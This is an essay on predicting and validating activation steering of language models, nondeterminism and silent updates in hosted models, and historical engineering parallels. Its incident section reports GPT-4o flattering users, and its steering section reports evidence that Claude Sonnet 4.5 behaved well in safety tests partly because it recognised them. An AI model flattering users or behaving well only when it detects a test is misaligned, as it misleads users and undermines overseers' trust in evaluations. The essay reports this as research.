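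An invented example shows why agreement between pairs matters. If two pairs have differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1), the steering vector is their average, (3, 0). Adding it moves the first pair's negative activation 90% of the way along the line to its positive one. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), they are just as large but mostly cancel, so the average is only (1, 0) and adding it moves the activation 10% of the way.

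A vector can also push an input away from the intended behaviour. If we add a third pair with a difference of (−3, 0) to the first two, the average becomes (1, 0), which points in the opposite direction to the third pair's difference. A behaviour such as "taking risks" might cause this problem if the model represents gambling and mountaineering differently, in which case the average suits neither very well.

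The thesis suggests that finding training prompts whose differences agree more doesn't improve the vector. Adding an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour made the differences agree more closely, but the resulting vectors steered no better overall. The instruction probably adds a shared component to every difference, whether or not that component helps with steering. Agreement is therefore useful for comparing behaviours under one recipe, but not for choosing between recipes.

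Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple for the behaviours that steer badly. That may be right, but one piece of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Even for a behaviour that steered badly, Braun found another direction that completely separated the positive and negative activations. The test used 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each, and with so many numbers per activation, some direction will separate almost any two groups.

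### When the right word is already visible

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applies the unembedding matrix to the activation at each layer and records how often the correct next token already has the highest score. If it often does, the layer represents the concept in a form that the model's output step can use, so adding a vector there should change the answer.

Billa tested this on 24 concepts, each with two groups of answers. In five models, a concept's highest score at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that scored close to zero and had almost no steering effect. Among concepts that scored above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two models but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three.

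These concepts were deliberately similar in format. When Billa compared tasks with different prompt formats and numbers of possible answers, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. This is a serious limitation when the next behaviour a team wants to steer may be very different from the last.

The score can also help choose a layer. On four of five tasks in Gemma-2-2B, the recommended layer gave at least 99.7% of the best layer's effect. On the fifth, geography, it gave 0.1%. All of these tests used single-token answers, so the method would need another measure for a property like formality, which has no one correct token.

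Billa's score and Braun's predictors both require access to a model's activations. Before collecting any pairs, a researcher can make only rougher forecasts from a written description of the behaviour, for example by applying Xu and colleagues' finding about broad traits and exact wording.

### New models and scaling laws

Predicting steering effects in a new model would save the most work. Billa found that scores from one model had rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.88 with steering effects in another. A team could screen concepts on a small model and then test the promising ones on a larger one, as long as the concepts resemble those Billa studied.

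In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast the smallest strength at which steering with a sparse autoencoder feature raises a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Their main predictor is crowding, the average cosine similarity between a feature's direction and those of its 50 nearest neighbours. A team can calculate this from the autoencoder's weights without running the language model. Crowded features tended to need less strength, perhaps because pushing along one of them also pushes along its neighbours. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were over three times as closely aligned with refusal as those of hard-to-steer features.

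The rank correlation between crowding and the required strength was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. But when Khan and colleagues used crowding and two other measures to predict the required strength, they explained at most 7% of its variation. Crowding can help researchers choose which feature to try first, but not what strength to use. The full procedure also still requires some experiments, because the features had already passed a test that involved clamping them.

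The rule failed in Qwen3-8B, where crowded features tended to need more strength (correlation 0.28). This relation disappeared among the features that reached the 10-point threshold. Someone who applied the rule from Gemma to Qwen would have started with the wrong features.

A scaling law, a formula relating steering effects to model size, would let researchers predict those effects in models that don't exist yet. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) shows how easily a false one can appear. In a series of Qwen3 models, steering at a fixed raw strength had a steadily larger effect in larger models. But the vector's length varied between 12% and 27% of the activation's length, with no clear relation to model size. Relative to the activation, the same raw strength was therefore more than twice as large in some models as in others. Four alternative versions of the analysis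 found no significant trend, although the test was too weak to rule out a moderate one.

*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) also found that the effect of steering varied with model size. It recommends tailoring the method to each model's size and structure, which in practice means testing it again on each model.

The most exact formula concerns the computation spent on a steering tool. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a second network on the activations that a small Llama model normally produces. After someone adds a steering vector, this network nudges the result back towards a normal activation while trying to keep the intended change. Its training error follows

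L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 × C^(−0.169)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Steering improved as this error fell. The exponent is small, so halving the part of the error above 0.52 takes about 60 times as much computation. A developer could use the formula to decide whether a larger network is worth its cost, but would still have to test each new behaviour.

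## Observation of deployed systems

Most laboratory tests last a few days. A company that uses a prompt to keep a model's replies formal needs it to work for months, on messages from real customers, even if the developer changes the model or the software around it. Long use can reveal faults that no benchmark was designed to find, but it usually lacks a control. If customers complain in June that the replies have become rude, the model, the prompt, the servers or the customers may have changed since May, and nobody ran the May system alongside the June one for comparison.

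Before looking for a cause, the company needs to know how much the replies vary when nobody has changed anything.

### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same reply

The temperature T divides every token's score z before the softmax:

p(token i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

With scores of 1 for "Dear" and 2 for "Hey", the chance of "Hey" is 73% at a temperature of 1 and 99.995% at 0.1. At temperature zero, the program takes the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding. This removes the randomness of sampling, but hosted models still sometimes give different replies to the same prompt.

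The remaining variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the total. If we keep three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 disappears in rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued in 2025 that the order of addition varies because the load on the server keeps changing (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*). Many engineers had assumed that it varies because a chip's parallel cores finish at unpredictable times, but the company argued that this is rarely the reason. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and its software chooses an order of addition to suit the batch's size. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch and still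 depend on which batch a request is in.

A tiny difference in scores matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an example in which one run gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two replies then continued from different words.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often batching changes a model's top choice. They ran a small Qwen model on the same texts alone and in batches of 32, and compared its top choice at 32,640 points. In BF16, a 16-bit format that many models use, 320 choices changed (about 1%). In FP16, which keeps more digits, 45 changed, and in the 32-bit format none did. Running the texts alone a second time changed nothing, so batching caused the changes.

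If each token has an independent 1% chance of changing, a 100-token reply has a 63% chance of at least one change. On school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the untreated model's replies differed somewhere between the two batch sizes.

A quick check can miss the effect of batch size on a model's output. With 384-token texts, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the top two scores at about 54% of points, but batches of 32 never did. With 512-token texts, no tested batch size changed the gap. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar irregularity with one prompt on Qwen3-8B. In a batch of 8 identical prompts, the reply differed at token 58 from the reply when the prompt was run alone, while batches of 32 and 128 gave exactly the same reply as the prompt run alone.

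Engineers can reduce or remove this variation, at a price. The costs and results below come from Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, who also summarise earlier work:

| Fix | What it does | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant software | Adds numbers in the same order for any batch size | Identical replies | About half the speed |
| 32-bit arithmetic | Keeps more digits | No changes in 32,640 choices | About twice the memory and computation |
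| Selective checking | Recomputes tokens that are nearly tied | Identical replies in Llama-3.1-8B | Recomputing 18.6% of tokens |
| Further training | Widens the gap between the top two tokens | Share of differing replies falls from 53.8% to 38.1% | 1.3 to 2.9 points of accuracy |

Whoever runs the model controls all four. Customers of a hosted model may not even be able to request greedy decoding. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 rejected the temperature setting when accessed through Amazon Bedrock. Customers without this control can still repeat each test several times and average the results.

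### How much scores vary between runs

Wording varies much more than scores do. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeated prompts 20 or 30 times at temperature zero. For GPT-4o mini, distinct replies averaged 24% of runs, or about seven in 30. But this measure counts a changed comma as a new reply, and even identical replies would score 3% to 5%.

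*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) repeated a test with greedy decoding on 6,596 worded versions of school mathematics problems. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of answers switched between right and wrong, about equally in both directions, so the average score hardly moved. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) ran each combination of model and prompt five times. The best and worst runs differed by 0.2 to 1.6 points, and the models' ranking stayed the same.

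Five identical runs of GPT-5 in *A Benchmark and Framework for Evaluating Next Action Predictions in Spreadsheets* (2026) scored between 22.3 and 24.0 on one task. This spread is small, but so are many reported improvements. The paper uses the first run as its representative result, and on this task that run happened to be the lowest of the five. A rival method that scored 23.5 would appear to beat GPT-5 by 1.2 points, although GPT-5 averaged 23.3.

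Hardware can affect scores more on small tests of long reasoning. Yuan and colleagues ran models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With 16-bit arithmetic (BF16), the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 points, or less than three of the competition's 30 questions. On a set of 500 problems, its standard deviation was 1 point. With 32-bit arithmetic, the competition score didn't vary.

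### The 2023 dispute about GPT-4

In the spring of 2023, many users felt that GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared OpenAI's March and June releases of the model and seemed to confirm it. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the first version of the study asked GPT-4 about 500 prime numbers, and the share it correctly called prime fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

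In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the test of whether GPT-4 could recognize primes included only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100% and one that always answered "no" would score zero. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". On this view, GPT-4's usual guess had changed, but it had not lost any ability.

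Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own, and accuracy still fell from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version. The June version labelled almost everything composite, as Narayanan and Kapoor had found. But the March version recognised about 70% of the composites, so it was not simply answering "prime" every time. The disagreement probably arose because the two sets of composites differed. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with a factor below 30, whereas roughly 95% of randomly chosen composites in this range have one. The March version could apparently recognise composites only when they had a small factor.

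The code test had a different scoring problem. Between March and June, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. After the researchers removed the extra text, the share that passed rose from 52% to 70%. The code had improved, but GPT-4 had become worse at following the instruction to write only code. This would still have caused a serious failure for a company whose software ran the replies directly.

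For prompt writers, the most useful result is how the benefit of asking for step-by-step thinking changed on the prime-number test:

| Model | Gain in March | Gain in June |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +24.4 points | +0.1 points |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.9 points | +15.8 points |

The same instruction to reason stopped working in GPT-4 and started working in the other model. GPT-4's average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4, so the June version was not following the instruction. This differs from a model that no longer needs the instruction because it already reasons by default.

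Chen and colleagues also measured how much answers vary when the same version of a model is run twice, a comparison that many reports of change lack. GPT-3.5 gave a different answer to 27% of opinion questions in June than in March. Running the March version twice changed 2.8% of its answers, and running the June version twice changed 7.0%. Random variation therefore can't explain most of the 27%.

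The researchers compared two versions with different names, so none of these changes was a silent update. People often miss this distinction. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), for example, still describes the fall from 52% to 10% as occurring "without any version change".

### Catching silent updates

A silent update changes how a hosted model behaves without notice to its users. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for such updates by sending 189 hosted models the single letter "x" every hour for over four months. Each time, they recorded the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens. These values fluctuate slightly, so they compared averages over 24 requests with averages over the next 24 and flagged only unusually large shifts. At GPT-4.1's prices, this costs about $0.14 a year per model, compared with $332 for a method that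 uses 100 exam questions.

There were 37 suspected changes, an average of 0.86 per model per year. None were in OpenAI's 19 models, though about six would be expected there at that rate. Thirty-four of the suspected changes were in models with downloadable weights. A company that hosts such a model can still change its number format, the software that runs it or the weights themselves.

The method can't tell these causes apart. Two hosting companies replied to the researchers' questions without giving details, though one said it made changes regularly. The method also works only where a host reveals log probabilities, as hosts did for 23% of the reachable models on OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this limit by searching for inputs where even a tiny change to the model greatly alters its output, and tests this approach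 on 131 hosted models.

Developers could make such detective work unnecessary. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documents and interfaces of nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. All nine gave their models dated or versioned names, but none gave outsiders a way to check that the model they were using was the one in the published safety tests. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for 19 months while DeepSeek changed the model behind it across ten releases. Such a check is technically possible, since the hosting company Replicate labels each model with a code calculated from its contents, which lets a researcher confirm that a later test uses the same model. The study measures disclosure, so it doesn't show how often undisclosed changes affect users.

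### Advice that developers have reversed

Developers' guides show that prompts can need revision even after an announced update. OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models advises against asking for step-by-step thinking, since the models already do it. Its 2025 guide to GPT-5 gives an example from Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. Cursor's prompt had urged earlier models to be thorough when gathering information. The same instruction led GPT-5 to repeat searches needlessly on small tasks, so Cursor softened it.

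Anthropic's guide similarly recommends calmer wording in prompts for its later Claude models. Users had written instructions such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" because older models used their tools too rarely. The newer models follow system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) more closely, so such wording may make them use the tools too often.

These reversals are based on experience that outsiders don't have, but the guides seldom report how large an effect was or how many prompts the developers tried, so the reversals are best treated as a list of things to test. The pattern in the advice also suggests that the first instructions for a company to recheck are those written to make up for a model's weakness, because a new model may no longer have it.

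### Accidents as natural experiments

A faulty update sometimes works as a natural experiment, because the system changes for reasons unrelated to research and people can compare its behavior before and after. Reversing the update gives a second comparison. If the fault then disappears, the update probably caused it, but if the update contained many changes, it may be unclear which one was responsible.

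Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives an unusually full account from April 2026. Users had complained for weeks that Claude Code, the company's coding tool, had become less capable. Anthropic found three causes:

- On March 4, it had lowered the default amount of reasoning, which it reversed on April 7.
- On March 26, it had introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, which it fixed on April 10.
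- On April 16, it had added length limits to the system prompt, including a maximum of 25 words between uses of a tool. It removed them on April 20.

The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Weeks of internal testing had found nothing wrong with the length limits. Anthropic then removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. In one test, the limits lowered scores by 3% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7.

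This is a controlled comparison, so it can isolate the effect of a line. Anthropic gives no margin of error. The worst result from a wide set of tests may be partly luck, though luck is less likely to affect two models in the same way. The experiment also can't show how much the limits contributed to the complaints, which began more than a month before Anthropic added the limits.

Some declines in output quality come from neither the prompt nor the model. InfoQ (2025) describes three overlapping infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in the summer of 2025. One sent requests to the wrong servers and, in its worst hour, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A customer who rewrote a prompt around the time Anthropic fixed the bug might have credited the new wording with the improvement.

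The system prompt was the main suspected cause of failures in Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users. xAI blamed two on employees and one on a bad update. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change telling it how to answer on a political topic. In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks. xAI said it had tested parts of the instructions separately and identified several lines as causes, including one about not being afraid to offend people who are "politically correct". That is the right kind of experiment, but outsiders can't judge how much each line mattered without published rates of such remarks for each version of the prompt.

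In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their bad ideas, and it withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said it believed that several changes had combined to cause this. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. The withdrawal is good evidence that the update as a whole caused the flattery. The role of the rewards is an inference, because isolating it would require training versions of the model with and without each change. OpenAI had also compared the update with the old model on a small group of users before release, but this test didn't catch the problem, and those users seemed to like the update.

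### Steering as a test instrument

Activation steering and concept intervention have a much smaller public record. The best-known example is a demonstration from May 2024, when Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was strongly amplified. The model brought the bridge into almost any conversation and sometimes described itself as the bridge. Anyone who tried it could see the feature's strong influence, but the demonstration had no control condition.

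Developers have since used steering to test models before release. One worry is that a model behaves well in a safety test because it recognises the test. Counting how often it remarks on being tested can show only a correlation with good behaviour. In the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic describes suppressing internal representations related to recognising a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios, which suggests that it had behaved well partly because it recognised the test. As with any steering result, researchers would need to compare the effect with that of control directions to show how much of it is specific to those representations.

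Steering may also change how people investigate a model. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) observed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers as they looked for faults in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one task, a word written on an object made the model misidentify it. In the other, changing a person's gender changed the job the model assigned to them.

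At first, participants could see only which sparse autoencoder features had contributed to a prediction. All eight reasoned from correlations, guessing that a feature was responsible because it ranked highly or looked relevant. The researchers then gave them sliders that set a feature's level a to

a' = a(1 + m)

where m runs from −1, which removes the feature, to 1, which doubles it. All eight now carried out a causal test, by changing a feature and checking whether the prediction changed. Six stated a hypothesis first. Everyone corrected both faults, including one person who fixed the first by trial and error without working out what was wrong.

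Steering always came second, so practice may account for some of the shift, and Labarta and colleagues don't credit it to steering alone. A second group that spent the same time without sliders would have helped separate the effect of steering from that of practice. The faults were also easy to see in the images, and all eight participants already worked in machine learning. Several realised that a change that corrected one image wouldn't necessarily work on others, and three worried that removing one feature might affect other features. Only one participant correctly understood what the slider did to the model.

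## How other crafts became engineering

All eight people in Labarta and colleagues' study used a slider to correct a model's faults, but only one correctly understood what the slider did. Similarly, aircraft designers in the 1920s could choose a propeller from published charts, although nobody had a complete theory of how air flows around a turning blade. Their experience bears on whether steering can become engineering before anyone understands what happens inside a model.

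### Forty-eight wooden propellers

William Durand and Everett Lesley tested 125 propellers at Stanford University between 1916 and 1926. *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* (Painter, 2023) reports that aircraft engineers used the resulting data for many years. Walter Vincenti, an engineer who became a historian of technology, made the tests a case study of parameter variation, which means measuring a device's performance repeatedly while systematically changing the device or its operating conditions. Hansen's *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling* traces the method back to Greek catapult builders. The method appealed to engineers because it let them solve a problem they only partly understood.

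The first 48 models, which Durand describes in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers*, covered every combination of five properties. The pitch, roughly the distance a blade would screw forward in one turn, was 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 times the diameter. It was either uniform or varied along the blade. The blades were narrow or wide, their outline was nearly straight or curved, and their driving face was flat or curved. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations.

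Durand and Lesley built all the propellers, so they could compare each one with others that differed from it in only one property, like the four physics prompts in the earlier example. They found that blades with a curved driving face absorbed 11% to 35% more power than otherwise identical blades with a flat one. Durand also listed, by number, propellers that did not follow some of the general rules.

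Operating conditions could have made the work endless. Ten airspeeds, ten rotation speeds and ten diameters would require 1,000 tests of each shape. Durand replaced all three with a single ratio, V/ND, where V is the airspeed, N the number of turns per second and D the diameter. It gives the distance the propeller moves forward per turn, measured in diameters. He assumed that thrust is proportional to the air's density ρ, the area the propeller sweeps and the square of the airspeed:

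T = c × ρ × D² × V²

For a given propeller shape, the coefficient c then depends only on V/ND. In consistent units, c is a pure number, so a value measured on a 3-foot model also applies to an 8-foot propeller at the same V/ND.

Durand worked through an example of how a designer can predict the performance of a propeller that nobody has built. The propeller is 8 feet in diameter and turns 20 times a second on an aircraft flying at 72 miles per hour, or 105.6 feet per second, so V/ND is 105.6 / (20 × 8) = 0.66. The designer looks up 0.66 on the charts for a model of the same shape and, using the air density at 3,000 feet, calculates a thrust of 347 pounds, a power requirement of 89.5 horsepower and an efficiency of 74%.

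The charts were trustworthy because Durand and Lesley checked the assumptions and measurements behind them. They tested four propellers of the same shape, with diameters from 30 to 48 inches, and the coefficients fell on nearly the same curve. Every day they recalibrated the spring that measured torque. Later they compared five full-sized propellers in flight with wind-tunnel models and found that efficiency was close to the model results, but thrust and power were 6% to 10% higher in flight (*Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight*, Durand and Lesley, 1926). Once designers knew the size of this error, they could allow for it. Weick's design system, in *Propeller Design A Simple System Based on Model Propeller Test Data III* (1926), is also based on model tests and includes adjustments for full-scale flight.

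### Why the charts don't carry over

A steering team could copy much of this by testing every combination of a few prompt components and publishing the failures along with the successes. It would have more trouble finding an equivalent of V/ND.

Durand could borrow his scaling law from physics. Sterrett's *Physically Similar Systems* traces the underlying idea to Newton, and 19th-century engineers had used it widely. Steering researchers do have some ratios without units, such as the length of a steering vector divided by the length of the activation. For such a ratio to serve as a scaling law, models of different sizes would also have to give nearly the same results at the same value, as propellers did at the same V/ND. Researchers could test this by steering small and large models at equal ratios and checking whether the formality scores follow one curve. The closest attempt, on the Qwen3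 models, showed that an apparent trend with model size could come from measuring strength in raw units, but it was too weak to establish a better rule.

Interpolation is also harder with prompts. A designer who has tested pitches of 0.7 and 0.9 can reasonably expect the thrust at 0.8 to fall between the two results, but no prompt lies halfway between "Reply formally" and "You are a diplomat". Steering strength does have intermediate values, which helps explain why Bigelow and colleagues could forecast the effects of new strengths so well.

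Finally, Durand's measurements remained useful for years because air doesn't change, whereas a developer may replace a language model within months. A chart for the old model then describes something few people still use. The test emails, scoring software and control directions may be more worth keeping than the chart, if a team can easily rerun the tests on each new model.

### When measurement alone stopped working

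Engineers later had trouble applying parameter variation to another aircraft part, the cowling, a metal cover around the engine. In the 1920s designers left the cylinders of air-cooled engines exposed because they assumed a full cover would make them overheat. Fred Weick, who had used the Stanford propeller data as a student, tested ten designs, from no cover to complete enclosure, at the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, the forerunner of NASA. With internal plates to guide the air, the full cowling kept the engine cool and reduced drag 2.6 times as much as the best conventional cover. It raised one aircraft's top speed from 118 to 137 miles per hour.

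Then the engineers fitted cowlings to a three-engine Fokker aircraft. The nose engine improved about as much as they expected, but the two under the wings didn't improve. Weick's team responded with more parameter variation. They fixed the problem without a detailed theory of the airflow, by trying 21 positions and finding that the engine should sit in line with the wing, with the propeller well ahead of it.

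By 1933 this approach had stalled. Drag measurements contradicted each other, and engineers suspected that something unpredictable was determining how well cowlings worked. Theodore Theodorsen, a physicist and engineer at the same laboratory, had already warned that a field needs theory as well as experiments once the facts become numerous and complicated. He suggested that the blunt rear of the engine housing was causing the strange readings. Earlier tests had mostly recorded only total drag and engine temperature. His group still tested many shapes, but they also measured air pressure inside and outside the cowling. They found that the early designs had cooled the engine by letting through far more air than it needed. Hansen credits this work with answering almost all the remaining questions about how cowlings worked.

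The Fokker result resembles a steering vector that works on ordinary requests but fails on jailbreaks. More testing may find a setting that works in both cases. If the results contradict each other, researchers may have to look at intermediate quantities inside the model, as Theodorsen did with pressure.

A theory can also make wrong predictions. Vincenti (2001), in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, recalls testing a new theory of supersonic wings in the 1940s. The theory predicted that a triangular wing would have less drag if its thickest part were further forward, but in the wind tunnel it had more. The theory ignored friction. Moving the thickest part forward made the air turbulent over about three quarters of the wing instead of a quarter, and the extra friction from the turbulence outweighed the predicted reduction in drag.

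Vincenti's team found this out by coating the wings with a liquid that dried faster where the air was turbulent. The theory correctly identified one cause of drag but omitted another, so it got the direction of the total effect wrong. An account of the formality variable in a language model could fail the same way if it left out politeness.

### The alchemy dispute

Machine-learning researchers argued about this in 2017, when Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht won an award at NIPS, a leading conference, for a paper they had written ten years earlier. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He complained that researchers relied on tricks that worked but that they didn't understand well.

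Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that inventing new methods is as legitimate a goal as understanding them, and that in the history of technology the working device has almost always come before the theory.

The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. Recht (2017), in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, explained that he and Rahimi had used "alchemy" to describe a method that gives practical results, not as an insult. Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, added that "math for math's sake won't help" and asked for simple experiments and theorems that a newcomer could follow. He has also recommended removing parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes, and checking whether a gain in one area causes a loss in another.

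The history of aircraft supports LeCun's point that a working device can come before the theory, since people flew before they had a full theory of propellers or cowlings. But it also supports Rahimi, who was asking for careful experiments, because the Wright brothers systematically tested wing shapes in a homemade wind tunnel before their first powered flight.

Cryptography is a less encouraging comparison because a code, unlike a propeller, has to withstand people looking for its weaknesses. Passing past tests is therefore weak evidence that it will survive the next attack. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) likens cryptography before Claude Shannon, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman to alchemy. Steering a chatbot's tone is closer to propeller design, but steering it to refuse dangerous requests is closer to cryptography and probably needs more theory.

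### Judging interpretability by measurable tasks

The argument returned in 2025, when Neel Nanda and colleagues made the case for pragmatic interpretability, which judges methods by how well they perform on measurable tasks and doesn't require a full explanation of the model first. Failure on a task shows up quickly, while an attractive explanation can survive for years if nobody tries to use it. Joshi and colleagues note that the approach has precedents in pragmatist philosophy and in earlier work that judged explanations by how useful they were for a purpose.

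They still object that success on the chosen task may not carry over to new conditions. They offer causal inference as a complement to pragmatic work, to state when success should carry over.

One argument for proving that a method can identify a concept is that the proof doesn't depend on the size of the model or the amount of data. This matters especially because models are replaced so often. Unlike a chart, the proof doesn't go out of date with the model, although somebody still has to check that its assumptions hold in the new one.

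Weick's cowling tests were pragmatic in this sense, and they produced large gains years before Theodorsen explained them. The same order seems reasonable for steering. Teams can start with measured tasks, as long as the tasks include the equivalent of the Fokker's wing engines, and turn to causal analysis when a method fails for no apparent reason. The causal critics would have a stronger case for starting that analysis earlier if they could use their framework to predict some of those failures.

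### Practices that could do the work

**Automated prompt optimisation** is the nearest thing to a wind tunnel for prompts. Designs vary, but a simple optimiser for formal emails might work like this, with invented numbers:

1. The company supplies a starting prompt, 20 test emails and a program that decides whether each reply is formal enough.
2. A language model reads the prompt and some replies that failed, and writes ten new prompts.
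3. The software runs all ten on the test emails and records how many replies pass.
4. It keeps the best three, and the language model writes ten variations on them.
5. After five rounds, the software returns the best of the 50 prompts.

Luck probably inflates the score of any prompt chosen for scoring high, so the company should retest the winner on new emails.

Prompt optimisers are already in use. Holtzman and Tan cite DSPy, a toolkit whose makers describe it as "programming—not prompting", as an example of prompting that gains respect under another name. In the chess tests, optimisation helped seven of eight models, but a prompt tuned on one model did not reliably help another.

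An optimiser doesn't show why the winning prompt scored best. That prompt may differ from the original in length, tone and examples all at once. The software may discard the 49 losing prompts, whereas Durand published charts for all 48 propellers. A team could recover some of this information by removing one part of the winning prompt at a time and testing what remains. This takes little work compared with the search and would show which parts to keep when the model changes.

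**Reporting guidelines** are checklists of what a study must disclose. Medical researchers have one for work with language models, called TRIPOD-LLM, which covers details such as the model version and the prompts. Steering needs something similar because past papers have left out such details. For example, some of the persona papers that *Principled Personas* reviewed didn't specify the model version. A checklist for steering vectors should also include the token position where researchers read the activations, since Ye and colleagues found that this choice alone could double the success rate. Disclosure lets others repeat a test, but it doesn't fix flaws in the test's design.

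Preregistration, or fixing the tests in advance, is still uncommon in this field. Luo and colleagues did it for SteerCheck and reported that their vector failed. Shih and colleagues set a pass mark in advance for one of their state-tracking tests, and Joshi and colleagues set one for agreement between the models that classified claims. Both teams reported missing their mark. Three cases can't establish that preregistration makes research more reliable, but they do show researchers publishing failures that they could have hidden by choosing the pass mark afterwards.

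**Version pinning** means requesting a dated version of a model instead of whichever one is current. This is easy to adopt, but Abraham and Bucknall found that outsiders usually can't check whether the model behind the name has changed. Durand and Lesley had a similar problem when the engine in their flight tests lost about 3.5% of its power over the summer, which they discovered by calibrating it before and after. A company can check a model for changes by running the same set of emails through it every day and looking for a shift in the scores.

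**Shared test suites** let different teams compare their methods. The 48 propellers were meant partly to give other laboratories something to check their own results against. AxBench already does this for steering, and several later methods report scores on it. But two papers with different set-ups reported widely different LoRA scores on the same small model, so a shared set of questions isn't enough. Teams also have to agree on the settings and, ideally, run one common method to check that their set-ups produce the same score.

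### A specification sheet for one vector

These practices would let a team write a specification sheet. Here is one for the formality vector, with invented numbers:

| Entry | Formality vector |
|---|---|
| Model version | One set of downloaded weights, identified by a code calculated from the file, run in 16-bit arithmetic |
| How to apply it | Add at layer 20, at every token of the reply |
| Operating range | Replies to English customer emails of 50 to 300 words, at strengths from 2 to 5; sentences become incoherent above 6 |
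| Expected effect | Average formality rises by 9, 15, 20 and 23 points at strengths 2, 3, 4 and 5; at strength 4, the 95% interval is 19 to 21, from 400 new emails |
| Failure rate on single inputs | At strength 4, 8% of replies become less formal (95% interval 6% to 11%) |
| Off-target cost | At strength 4, correct answers to product questions fall by 1 point (interval 0 to 2), and refusals of jailbreaks fall by 6 points (interval 3 to 9) |
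| Controls passed | At equal disturbance to neutral text, beats all 200 random vectors and 196 of 200 scrambled-label vectors; makes angry letters more formal but no milder |
| Recalibration | Rerun 50 reference emails at strength 4 after any software change; investigate if the average rise falls outside 16 to 24 points |

Researchers have already measured most of these things, though rarely all for the same vector. Luo and colleagues tested against matched controls and looked at the worst inputs, while Goyal and Daumé measured the loss of resistance to jailbreaks. The permitted emails and strengths are what Woodward would call the range over which the relation is invariant. An engineer can fill in the sheet without a complete account of what the vector represents, although the test with angry letters rules out one wrong account.

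A company could use the sheet much as a designer used Durand's charts. Suppose its email replies average 62 points for formality and it wants 75. The 13-point rise it needs is two thirds of the way between the effects at strengths 2 and 3, so it should start at a strength of about 2.7. If the failure rate there is similar to the rate at strength 4, about 800 of every 10,000 replies will be less formal than they would have been without the vector. The company can decide whether that is acceptable before it uses the vector.
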